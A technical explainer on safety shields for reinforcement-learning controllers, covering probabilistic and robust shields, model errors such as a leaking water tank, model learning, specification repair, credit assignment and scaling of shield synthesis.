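On the coin plant, the controller now has to assign levels to heads and tails before the toss, and their average must not exceed 0.5. The heads-only controller assigns 1 to heads and 0 to tails, and the tails-only controller does the opposite. The shield then allows all of their actions. The always-fatal controller would need level 1 on both sides, for an average of 1, so the shield rejects its assignment. The shield can now distinguish the controllers after heads because they have already assigned a level to tails.

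The theorem still holds, because it concerns shields that receive only a history and a choice among the plant's own actions. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires additional information from the controller. It also rejects some controllers whose physical behaviour is safe. For example, it would reject the heads-only controller if that controller mistakenly assigned level 1 to both sides, even though the controller would never have used its allowance after tails.

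*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to other safety properties and to unknown transition probabilities, and calls the allowance a "violation budget". Its main result is that, under mild assumptions, every controller that the shield admits is safe and the shield admits every safe controller. Here too, a controller chooses both an action and a division of its budget, so a safe controller is admissible in the sense that *some* division of the budget lets it behave as before. The result therefore does not establish strong safety and strong permissiveness together.

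The shield's conditions keep the total risk below the limit however the controller divides it, even adversarially. However, engineers can no longer attach a shield to every finished controller as it is. An ordinary drone controller outputs only a direction, so they have to train a new one that also outputs safety levels, or add a rule that chooses the levels for it.

The theorem applies again if the rule is fixed. Suppose the rule always assigns 0.5 to each side of the coin. The combined device then depends only on the history and the controller's choice, and it allows the fatal action with probability up to 0.5 on each side. This is the saturated shield with *p* = 0.5, which blocks both the heads-only and the tails-only controller.

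## What is left of the guarantee when the plant model is wrong?

The shield's guarantee holds for any controller, even an adversarial one, but only if the plant behaves as the abstraction allows. Once the plant does anything the abstraction excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

This asymmetry comes from the way the game defines its safe states. Each game state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. Let Q be all states of the specification automaton and F those in which the specification still holds. Let Q_M be all states of the abstraction and F_M those in which the plant has kept to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues define the safe set as

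(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

The first part contains the pairs in which the specification holds. The second contains every pair in which the abstraction has failed, even if the specification has failed too. A flooded tank therefore counts as a win for the shield if the water rose in a way the model excludes.

Once the abstraction has failed, the game is in the paradise state, and every action leads back to it. A pre-shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, so it now allows every action. Implemented literally, the construction permanently disables the shield at the first reading inconsistent with the model. An implementation could at least raise an alarm at that point, because the reading proves the abstraction is wrong.

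### A leak in the water tank

The water tank's shield assumes an outflow of at most 1 litre per second and lets the controller close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. The valve must then stay closed for three seconds. If a leak raises the outflow to 2 litres per second and the controller closes the valve at 4 litres, the tank runs dry after two seconds, one second before the valve can reopen.

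| Seconds after closing | Lowest level in the model | Level with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 litres | 4 litres |
| 1 | 3 litres | 2 litres |
| 2 | 2 litres | 0 litres |
| 3 | 1 litre | 0 litres |

The tank is empty after two seconds. The reading of 2 litres after the first second already contradicts the model, so from then on the shield allows both actions. The controller can reopen the valve at once, which breaks the wear rule, or leave it closed and let the tank run dry.

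With a correct model, the algorithm would have reported that no shield exists, because the inflow can be as low as 1 litre per second and the level could then fall even with the valve open. If the inflow were always 2 litres per second, a shield would exist, and it would stop an open valve from closing when the level is below 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 litres.

Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If the outflow is 1.2 litres per second and the valve closes at 4.5 litres, the level falls to 3.3, 2.1 and then 0.9 litres. The shield reads whole litres, so it receives 4, 3, 2 and 0. Only the last reading contradicts the model, and an alarm would then come too late because the level is below the required 1 litre.

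### Dynamics, perception, missing information and delay

The leak makes the model's *dynamics* wrong. The readings are correct, but the model predicts the wrong next ones. The shield needs either a model broad enough to include the leak or a way to correct the model.

Errors of *perception* are worse in one respect, because the shield may never receive a contradictory reading. Suppose a drone's camera classifies a glass façade as open sky, and the drone is labelled as being in free air until it hits the glass. These labels satisfy the specification and fit the abstraction, so the proof holds for the labels but does not prevent the crash.

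A shield can allow for such errors if engineers know how large they can be. If the tank's gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres, the shield can check each action against every level within 2 litres of the reading. It then lets an open valve close only at readings of 6 litres or more, and a closed valve open only at readings of 91 litres or less. For a camera, engineers usually have at best an error rate from test images, which doesn't show how often errors occur in a row. A façade that looks like sky in one image probably looks like sky in the next, so a camera that misses a building in 1% of images probably misses it three times in a row more often than the one in a million expected if errors were independent.

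With *partial observation*, the readings are correct but incomplete. Every abstraction leaves things out, which is harmless as long as it covers all their possible values and the shield can still find an action that is safe for all of them. Suppose the tank's gauge fails completely. The shield can still compute a range for the level from the last reading and the commands since. With the valve closed, this range widens by 1 litre every second, because the outflow can be anything from 0 to 1 litre per second. With the valve open, it widens by 2 litres every second. The permitted levels span only 98 litres, so no shield can guarantee the tank's safety for more than 98 seconds. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) cites work that guarantees safety under partial observation if the plant's transition structure is known.

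*Delay* also means that a reading corresponds to a range of possible levels, but the range stays the same size. If readings are one second old and the valve has been open, the level may have risen by 2 litres since. The shield then has to close the valve above a reading of 95 litres instead of 97. If the valve has been closed, the level may have dropped by 1 litre, so the shield has to open it below 3 litres instead of 2.

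### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Engineers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities that a probabilistic shield needs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each probability with an interval and computes a robust shield, which keeps to the limit even for the worst values in the intervals.

The intervals matter most when the data contain no accidents. If a drone has flown through a shortcut 200 times without a crash, the simplest estimate of the crash probability is zero. The paper instead uses *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, which contain the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, the interval here runs from 0 to 1.8%. If the model has 10,000 such intervals and all of them must be correct at once with 95% confidence, each must be wider, and the upper limit for the same 200 flights rises to about 6.2%.

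Wider intervals make the shield stricter. In the earlier drone example, with a limit of 20%, a shortcut with a crash probability of exactly 10% leaves a violation budget of 11.1%, which covers the landing's 10% risk. If the data only show that the shortcut's crash probability is between 8% and 12%, the worst-case budget is (0.2 − 0.12)/0.88 = 9.1%, which is too small for the controller to choose the shortcut with probability 1. Showing that the shortcut is acceptable would take more than 3,000 trial flights, even if only this one interval had to hold at 95% confidence.

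By the safety theorem, if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits keeps the risk on the real plant within the limit. This guarantee is statistical in two ways. Harm can still occur in a share of runs up to the limit, and unlucky data can produce intervals that miss a true probability. With 95% confidence, up to one data set in twenty may produce a shield with no valid guarantee.

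Samples alone also cannot show that a transition is impossible. The paper therefore assumes that engineers know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability, p_min, of any possible transition. In the second case, the program can rule out unobserved transitions once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones sum to more than 1 − p_min.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety requirement in all six, and as the data grew, their rewards approached those of a shield built from the exact model. Shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently failed the safety requirement with small and moderate samples. In one Pac-Man version, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.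 Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, with three random seeds, so the case for safety rests mainly on the theorem.

The guarantee holds while the controller learns, but not while engineers collect the data for the model. In the experiments, this data came from a simulator, where crashes do no harm. But if the simulator leaves out a leak, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities.

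### Learning the model while the plant runs

Without a simulator, the data have to come from the plant itself. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the controller collect these data while it learns. They assume the possible transitions are known but not their probabilities. By default, their program updates its estimates and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

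The shield allows an action if the controller can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Suppose an action's risk, estimated from data, is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower one and allows it.

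A robust shield can get stuck blocking an action because there is too little data on it, since blocking the action prevents more data from being collected. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller take a random action in 5% of steps, ignoring the shield. When they restricted these random actions to those the shield allowed, the controller stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, which kept it from discovering better ones in two of the five test tasks.

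The random actions rule out any safety guarantee during learning, and the guarantee afterwards is weak. Only one of the three estimation methods that Brorholt and colleagues compare has a statistical guarantee for finite data, and it is not the default. The shield also ignores risk from earlier steps, so even correct intervals would not limit the total risk of a run.

In the most dangerous tasks, the results were still much better with a shield than without one. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, averaged over 100 repetitions with the default settings.

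| Task | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| choosing between a safe and a risky road | 0.0% |
| avoiding sinkholes | 3.6% |
| visiting checkpoints near a gravity well | 3.9% |
| walking around a predator | 4.5% |
| avoiding another aircraft | 8.3% |

Unshielded controllers were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes in the road task and 99.2% in the gravity task. The aircraft result exceeds the 5% that the shield's main rule allows. In the aircraft task, the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule, because the other aircraft moves at random and learning its behaviour takes more data. The robust shield also kept the controller on the first route that looked fairly safe, even though unexplored routes might have been safer.

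How far the shield looks ahead also matters. In the road task, the shield made no difference when it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer. When it looked ahead 100 steps, the length of the road, the controller took the safe road every time.

### A backup policy instead of a model

*RECREG* trains two policies at once. The *task policy* pursues the reward, and the *backup policy* tries only to avoid harm. At step *t*, the shield allows the task policy's action if the probability of harm is below a threshold ε_t, assuming that the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

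The thresholds must add up to at most ε, the risk limit for the whole run. If ε is 5% and a run has 100 steps, each step can have a threshold of 0.05%. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a shrinking series that starts at about 3.0% and 0.8% and falls to 0.03% by the tenth step. They state a theorem that the total risk then stays within ε for any task policy, provided the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε.

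These conditions seem slightly too weak. Suppose ε is 10%, the thresholds for the two steps are 4% and 6%, and the first step has a 9% risk that no policy can avoid. The backup policy acts first because 9% exceeds the 4% threshold. At the second step, the task policy takes an action with an avoidable risk of 5%, which is below the 6% threshold. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 13.6%, which exceeds ε. The argument works if the sum of the thresholds and the backup policy's initial risk is at most ε.

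How the shield estimates the risk depends on what is known about the plant:

- In the *exact* mode, the transition probabilities are known and the guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- In the *model-based* mode, the program estimates the probabilities from the transitions it has observed. The guarantee becomes statistical and begins only after enough visits to every combination of state and action.
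- In the *model-free* mode, the program learns the risk of each action directly. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this estimate converges, but not that it is safe after any particular amount of data.

The last two modes also need a finite horizon *H* within which any unacceptable risk shows up. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it within a few seconds.

"Enough visits" can be an enormous number. The theorem requires a number of visits to each combination that grows in proportion to

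(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the permitted estimation error and δ the permitted probability of a wrong result. For 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 steps, an error of 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 900 million visits per combination, leaving aside a constant factor. These must include the dangerous combinations, which a shield is supposed to prevent. For a physical plant, then, the model-based theorem says little about safety during learning.

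In small simulated tasks with ten random seeds, both learned modes nearly always reached the required safety probability by the end of training. The exceptions were mainly in larger state spaces. A version for images, which uses a neural network as the plant model, earned high rewards with few violations in the Atari game Seaquest. Its guarantee depends on the network being accurate enough.

### Repairing a broken assumption

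The statistical methods assume that the plant's probabilities stay fixed, so data collected before a leak don't apply to the tank afterwards. Georgescu and colleagues' specification repair can respond to such changes.

In the mine example, the pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the requirements contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Normal operation then pauses while the repair program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all its requirements. If it cannot, the tool computes a strategy for the plant that would make the system violate them, and the repair program uses this strategy to weaken the requirements.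 The tool then computes a new shield.

In the mine, the new requirement is to pump when the water is high *and there is no methane*. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is achievable, that it is consistent with the events so far, and that the plant's current state lies in the new winning region. The guarantee remains absolute for plants that meet the new assumptions, and it doesn't depend on estimating probabilities.

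But the theorem does not determine which requirement to give up. In the leaking tank, the level has fallen to 2 litres after one second. The wear rule requires the valve to stay closed for two more seconds, so the system cannot respect both that rule and the minimum level. An engineer would give up the wear rule, but a repair that gave up the minimum level would also satisfy the theorem. The method also needs a plant that can wait during the repair, which may be possible for a mine pump but not for a drone in flight.

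To test the method, Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers in a mine where the original assumption held, then deployed them where it didn't. The table shows the average results in deployment. Success means meeting the *repaired* requirements.

| Controller | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| synthesised from the original specification | 0% | −821 |
| synthesised from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
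| learned, with a fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| learned, with a repairing shield | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield in the table allows every action once the requirements contradict each other. The repairing shield earned only slightly less reward than the fixed shield and far more than the fully synthesised controller.

In Seaquest, once the submarine's oxygen fell to a certain level, it drained twice as fast as the model assumed. Fixed shields based on the original model failed in almost every evaluation episode. The repairing shield always kept the oxygen from running out, partly by giving up the requirement to reach divers at some depths. A shield synthesised with the correct oxygen model from the start was just as safe and earned an average reward of 75.6, against 58.8 for the repairing shield.

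### Supervisors that miss by a limited distance

Another option, from supervisory control, is to plan for limited disturbances and bound how far the result can fall short. *On Robust Supervisory Control of Metric Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks that a system must complete in finite time. It defines a distance between every two states and a disturbance limit for each state. If a controllable event should lead to state *y*, the disturbance can divert the plant to another possible next state whose distance from *y* is below the limit. Uncontrollable events always lead to the state specified in the model.

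A supervisor is *σ-robust* if every run under these disturbances comes within distance σ of completing the task. One algorithm determines whether a σ-robust supervisor exists for a given σ by solving a game between the supervisor and the disturbance. A second algorithm looks for the smallest σ for which one exists.

In one example, a robot in an eight-room office has to send the mail and then make coffee. The coffee room is at distance 2 from the mail room, but its disturbance limit is 3. When the robot tries to go there, the disturbance keeps it in the mail room, so it never makes the coffee. A 2-robust supervisor still exists, because the robot sends the mail and ends up within distance 2 of the coffee room.

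The guarantee is absolute and involves no learning, but it requires knowing the disturbance limits in advance, and it concerns reaching a goal. For safety, the corresponding precaution is a margin around the harmful states. The water tank's specification includes a margin of 1 litre. If the outflow is 1.2 litres per second, a valve that closes at 4 litres reopens with 0.4 litres left, which violates the specification but does not empty the tank. At 2 litres per second, the margin is too small, and the tank runs dry before the valve reopens.

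## What does shielding do to learning, and how large a system can it handle?

A shield changes the experience a controller learns from, because the plant sometimes executes an action other than the one the controller proposed. Learning can still succeed if the plant and the shield together behave like an ordinary MDP.

### Why learning can still converge

*Q-learning* keeps a table with a Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the value of the action towards

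r + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. On a finite MDP, the table provably converges to the correct values if the controller keeps trying every action in every state and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that convergence proofs carry over to shielded learning. They build a new MDP in which each state pairs a state of the plant with a state of the shield. With a pre-shield, only the actions on the shield's list are available. With a post-shield, every action is available, but an unsafe action has the same effects as its replacement. In both cases, the probabilities of the next states depend only on the current pair and the action, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one. It finds the best policy under the shield, which may receive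 less reward than the best policy without it.

One condition is that the controller can observe the shield's state. Suppose the water tank contains 50 litres and the controller proposes "close". The valve closes if it has been open for three seconds, but if it has been open for only one, the shield keeps it open because of the wear rule. If the controller observes only the water level, the same action at the same level has different effects for a reason hidden from it. For a rule without memory, such as "two robots never collide", the plant's state may already determine what the shield will do, in which case the controller doesn't need to observe the shield's state.

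The other condition is that the shield replaces actions by a fixed rule. The rule may be random, but its probabilities must not change during training. Shields that engineers repair or recompute during training meet this condition only once they stop changing. A rule that substitutes the safe action with the highest Q-value also violates the condition, because the Q-values change as the controller learns. A ranking avoids this problem, because the proof treats the whole ranking as the controller's action, and the shield always chooses from it in the same way.

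The argument only extends existing convergence proofs to shielded learning. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, generally has no such proof even without a shield.

### Which action gets the credit?

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to decide which action to update. Suppose a drone proposes to fly north into a building, the shield sends it east, and the flight goes on to earn a return of 5. The main options lead to different values for "north":

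| Update after the replacement | Value learned for "north" |
|---|---|
| credit "north" with the reward received | about 5 |
| give "north" a penalty of 10 | about −10 |
| update only "east" | stays at its initial value |

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the first two options, both of which also credit "east" with the real reward. If "north" gets the reward too, the controller has no reason to prefer "east". It may propose "north" forever, which is harmless while the shield is attached. If engineers removed the shield after training, the drone would fly into the building.

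With a penalty, the controller can learn that "north" is bad without ever hitting the building. The final policy may still contain unsafe actions, for example in dangerous states that training never reached, where the controller received no penalties. The shield therefore has to stay on in this case too.

A less obvious drawback of updating only "east" is that "north" can stay overvalued. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and every real flight from this state has a return of about −8. "North" keeps its value of 0, so it looks like the best action and the controller keeps proposing it. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the update rule takes the maximum over all next actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of deep Q-learning for pre-shields that takes the maximum only over safe actions. This stops the error from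 spreading, but the value of "north" remains meaningless, so removing a pre-shield after training is also dangerous.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the plant executed. Krasowski and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the algorithm. An *off-policy* algorithm such as Q-learning can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, so crediting the executed action suits it. An *on-policy* algorithm assumes that its data come from its current policy, so crediting the proposed action may suit it better, although the result of that action then depends on the shield's replacement rule.

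The type of intervention also affects which safe actions the controller tries. If a policy chooses north, east and south with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and north is unsafe, the plant receives the following mix:

| Intervention | East | South |
|---|---|---|
| pre-shield removes north | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| post-shield picks a safe action at random | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| post-shield always substitutes south | 0.30 | 0.70 |

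The pre-shield preserves how often the controller chooses each safe action relative to the others. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one encourages exploration, while replacing it with a fixed safe one makes the controller try that action far more often than it otherwise would. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, a shield can substitute the closest safe value, but the controller then tries the limit of the safe range disproportionately often.

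### Does a shield speed up learning?

Shielding speeds up learning in most of the published experiments. Alshiekh and colleagues tested four tasks in 2017. In one, a robot in a 9 × 9 grid had to leave a bomb within two steps. Another used a 15 × 9 grid with an opponent circling its centre. Synthesising the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. The shielded robots tended to learn faster, partly because each time the shield replaced an action, the robot updated several actions at once, up to four when it ranked three.

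In the larger grid, the only shielded version that found the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. The versions that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse routes. A penalty can therefore make learning worse, even though it is meant to teach safe behaviour.

In the car simulation, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Synthesis took 2 seconds, and the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. Alshiekh and colleagues designed the water tank's energy use to have several local minima, so that a controller could get stuck at a mediocre water level. Two learning algorithms found the best policy both with and without a shield, but they found it much sooner with the shield.

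The exception was the Atari game Seaquest, where the controller learned no better with the shield than without it. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers when it still had enough oxygen, and there were no violations. The controller received only the screen image, while the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator, so the test did not include perception errors.

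*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two demonstrations with drones, both using pre-shields and a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. In the first, a drone had to deliver a package while the shield protected it from an adversarial second drone. Averaged over five runs, the shielded controller reached its final reward without any collisions and in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. It learned faster because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone. The unshielded controller eventually earned a similar reward.

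In the second demonstration, each grid cell had a wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed an action if the drone could then keep its risk of a crash within 0%, 3% or 5%. The results were:

| Shield | Learned route | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | the shortest and narrowest | lower than with a limit of 3% or 5% |
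| limit of 3% or 5% | between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls | highest |
| limit of 0% | all the way around the building | lower than with a limit of 3% or 5% |

An unshielded controller could also have flown the better route, so its lower reward reflects a failure to learn that route. The shield helped by removing risky alternatives.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger effect in a 2026 experiment on a grid world with an adversary. The controller received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point if the adversary caught it and 0.01 points per step. A shield with a risk limit of zero let the controller learn the route quickly. Without a shield, the controller never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training. These results are also averages over five runs, and the grid is small.

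Krasowski and colleagues compared several provably safe methods on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All the methods kept the plant safe, and the trained controllers performed about as well as unsafe ones. One new method restricts continuous actions in advance by rescaling them. If the full steering range is −10 to 10 and the safe range is −2 to 2, a proposal of 5 becomes 1. The method needs both ranges to have the same centre. If the safe range were −2 to 8, it could still use only −2 to 2, which would rule out many safe actions.

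### When a shield lowers the reward

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared controllers that trained with a shield to controllers that received one only after training. (They call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, so the terms have a different meaning in their paper.) The five tasks included a bouncing ball, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They repeated training ten times per setting and evaluated each controller on 1,000 runs.

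Controllers trained with the shield performed better. The difference was large in a cruise-control task, where a car follows another as closely as possible without crashing. For the late shield, which is added only after training, Brorholt and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing among safe replacement actions.

| Shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| after training, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
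| after training, chosen to reduce interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| after training, chosen to reduce cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| after training, chosen by the controller's Q-values | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| active during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Attaching a post-shield to a finished policy is convenient, but even the best shield added this way had a cost 56% higher than the shield that was active during training. A controller that trains without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. When the shield later blocks those actions, the rest of the strategy no longer works well.

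Safety itself also raised average costs in these tasks. Unshielded controllers with small penalties for violations had the lowest average costs, but they violated the safety requirement. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not reliably eliminate them.

An imprecise shield can lower the reward further. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, trained a simulated satellite to visit moving targets while avoiding obstacles. Its return was 1.123 without a shield and 0.786 with a shield based on an ordinary grid, which wrongly treated a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe. A more precise shield raised the return to 1.499. The results were similar in a task where a cart balances a pole and is penalized for leaving its area. The ordinary-grid shield raised the average penalty from 0.007 to 0.019, and the more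 precise one lowered it to 0.001.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can also hurt learning because it keeps the controller out of unsafe states. Visiting those states sometimes helps the controller understand its task and generalise to new situations.

### Why the number of states explodes

Solving a safety game takes time linear in the game's size, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With *n* variables that each take *k* values, there are *k*ⁿ combinations. A drone on a 100 × 100 grid has 10,000 possible positions. Two drones have 100 million combinations of positions, and three have a trillion.

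Dividing continuous variables into smaller cells further increases the number of states. When Brorholt and colleagues halved the cell width for the oil pump, the number of cells rose from 280,000 to 1.1 million and the computation time from 3 minutes to 32. No shield existed with the larger cells. Synthesis must account for every position the plant could have within its current cell, so each predicted step adds uncertainty, and with large cells the algorithm may remove every state.

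According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The limit also depends on the tool. TempestPy, for example, can handle only small state spaces because its underlying program lists every state individually. Its developers plan to add *symbolic* methods, which describe large sets of states with compact formulas.

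The simplest remedy is to leave out variables that do not affect safety. In the pole-balancing task, the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. The shield only has to keep the pole upright, and the equations for the pole don't contain the cart's position or velocity. Brorholt and colleagues could therefore use a 30 × 30 grid with 900 cells. The same resolution in all four variables would require 30⁴ = 810,000 cells. The learned controller still receives the cart's position and velocity and has to keep the cart in place.

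### Sampling the plant

Proving which cells the plant can reach from each cell takes a long time, even for a moderate number of cells. For the bouncing ball, where a controller must keep the ball moving with as few hits as possible, computing a shield this way took 41 hours on a grid of 3.6 million cells. Brorholt and colleagues replaced the proof with simulation. In each cell, their program starts the ball from 16 evenly spaced combinations of height and velocity, simulates one control step, and records the cells the ball reaches. This took 19 minutes on the same grid.

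The simulation can miss a transition, so the resulting shield isn't proven safe. Testing revealed an unsafe run when the shield was built with only four starting points per cell and a coarser grid, but shields built with denser sampling passed the tests. For the oil pump, cruise control and voltage converter, Brorholt and colleagues report 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe.

The controller in these tests acted at random. A guarantee for every controller would also have to cover one that steers toward the missing transitions, and reinforcement learning may produce such a controller if those transitions lead to higher rewards.

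### Grids that fit the plant

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues reduce the number of cells by changing the coordinates. Suppose an object circles an obstacle. On a grid of horizontal and vertical positions, its path cuts diagonally through the cells, and the algorithm finds a possible route into the obstacle from every cell, so it marks the whole grid as unsafe. If the grid instead uses angle and distance from the centre, the object's distance stays constant, and a single boundary separates the safe orbits from the obstacle.

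For the bouncing ball, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* replaces height *p* with mechanical energy. For a ball with a mass of 1 kilogram and velocity *v*, this is

E = 9.81*p* + ½*v*².

The ball's energy stays constant while it rises or falls freely. A grid of energy and velocity needs 650 cells, while a grid of height and velocity needs 520,000. Energy and height would not work because they do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

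The paper compares the new shield's computation time of 1.3 seconds with the earlier 19 minutes. The 19 minutes was for the grid of 3.6 million cells, so the saving over a grid of 520,000 cells is probably smaller. For the satellite, the new coordinates reduced the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300 and the computation time from 161 seconds to 10.

The program computes each transition by converting a cell back to the original coordinates, applying the plant's dynamics and converting the result to the new coordinates. If this calculation covers every possible next state, the shield is also safe in the original coordinates. Someone still has to find suitable coordinates. For the satellite and the ball, they came from physical knowledge. For the pole, the researchers ran three rounds of the algorithm on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the approximate boundary of the safe region, and measured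 angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

### Checking only the near future

A shield can also do its calculations for only the current state while the plant runs. It needs no table of all possible states, but it must finish each calculation before the next command is due. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method based on *model predictive control*, which plans a short sequence of actions at every step. The sequence must start as close as possible to the proposed action, remain safe throughout, and end in a state from which a known backup controller can keep the plant safe forever. If the search fails, the shield continues with the plan from the previous step.

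Suppose the car approaching a cliff travels at 20 metres per second and may need 50 metres to stop. At 75 metres from the edge, the controller proposes to hold its speed for one second. The car would then be 55 metres away and could still stop, so the shield accepts the action and stores "brake until stationary" as its plan. At 55 metres, the controller proposes to hold speed again. This would leave the car 35 metres away, where it might not stop in time, so the shield follows the stored plan instead and the car stops at least 5 metres from the edge.

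A one-step check would accept the second proposal, but this check rejects it because it also requires a safe final state. Finding such a state is harder when other objects move. For example, a stationary car won't go over a cliff, but other traffic can still hit it. Krasowski and colleagues know of no simple way to preserve the guarantee when the set of safe final states changes over time. Provably safe methods therefore often weaken the requirement by not counting unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations.

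### Numbers and changing limits

Some requirements include numerical comparisons, such as "if the level is above 93.5 litres, the valve stays closed". *Linear temporal logic modulo theories* allows such comparisons in the specification. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites work that uses this logic to synthesise shields for infinite or continuous domains. An algorithm can treat each comparison as a statement that is true or false, and use the rules of arithmetic to exclude impossible combinations, such as a level that is both above 93.5 litres and below 50. The size of the problem then depends on the comparisons and how they relate to each other, rather than on the number of possible water levels.

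Engineers may also want to change a safety limit after synthesis. TempestPy applies a probability threshold to its stored results, so raising the limit from 1% to 5%, for example, requires no new analysis of the model.

Changing what counts as harm is more difficult. Suppose a drone can enter a one-way corridor that splits into two branches, each leading to a different area. A shield that forbids only one of the areas lets the drone enter the corridor, because it can take the other branch. If both areas are closed, allowing only the actions that both shields permit still lets the drone into the corridor, where it has no safe action. A correct shield requires solving the game for both restrictions together. Engineers can prepare for changing restrictions by adding the current ones to the state, but ten areas that may each be open or closed would multiply the size of the game by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
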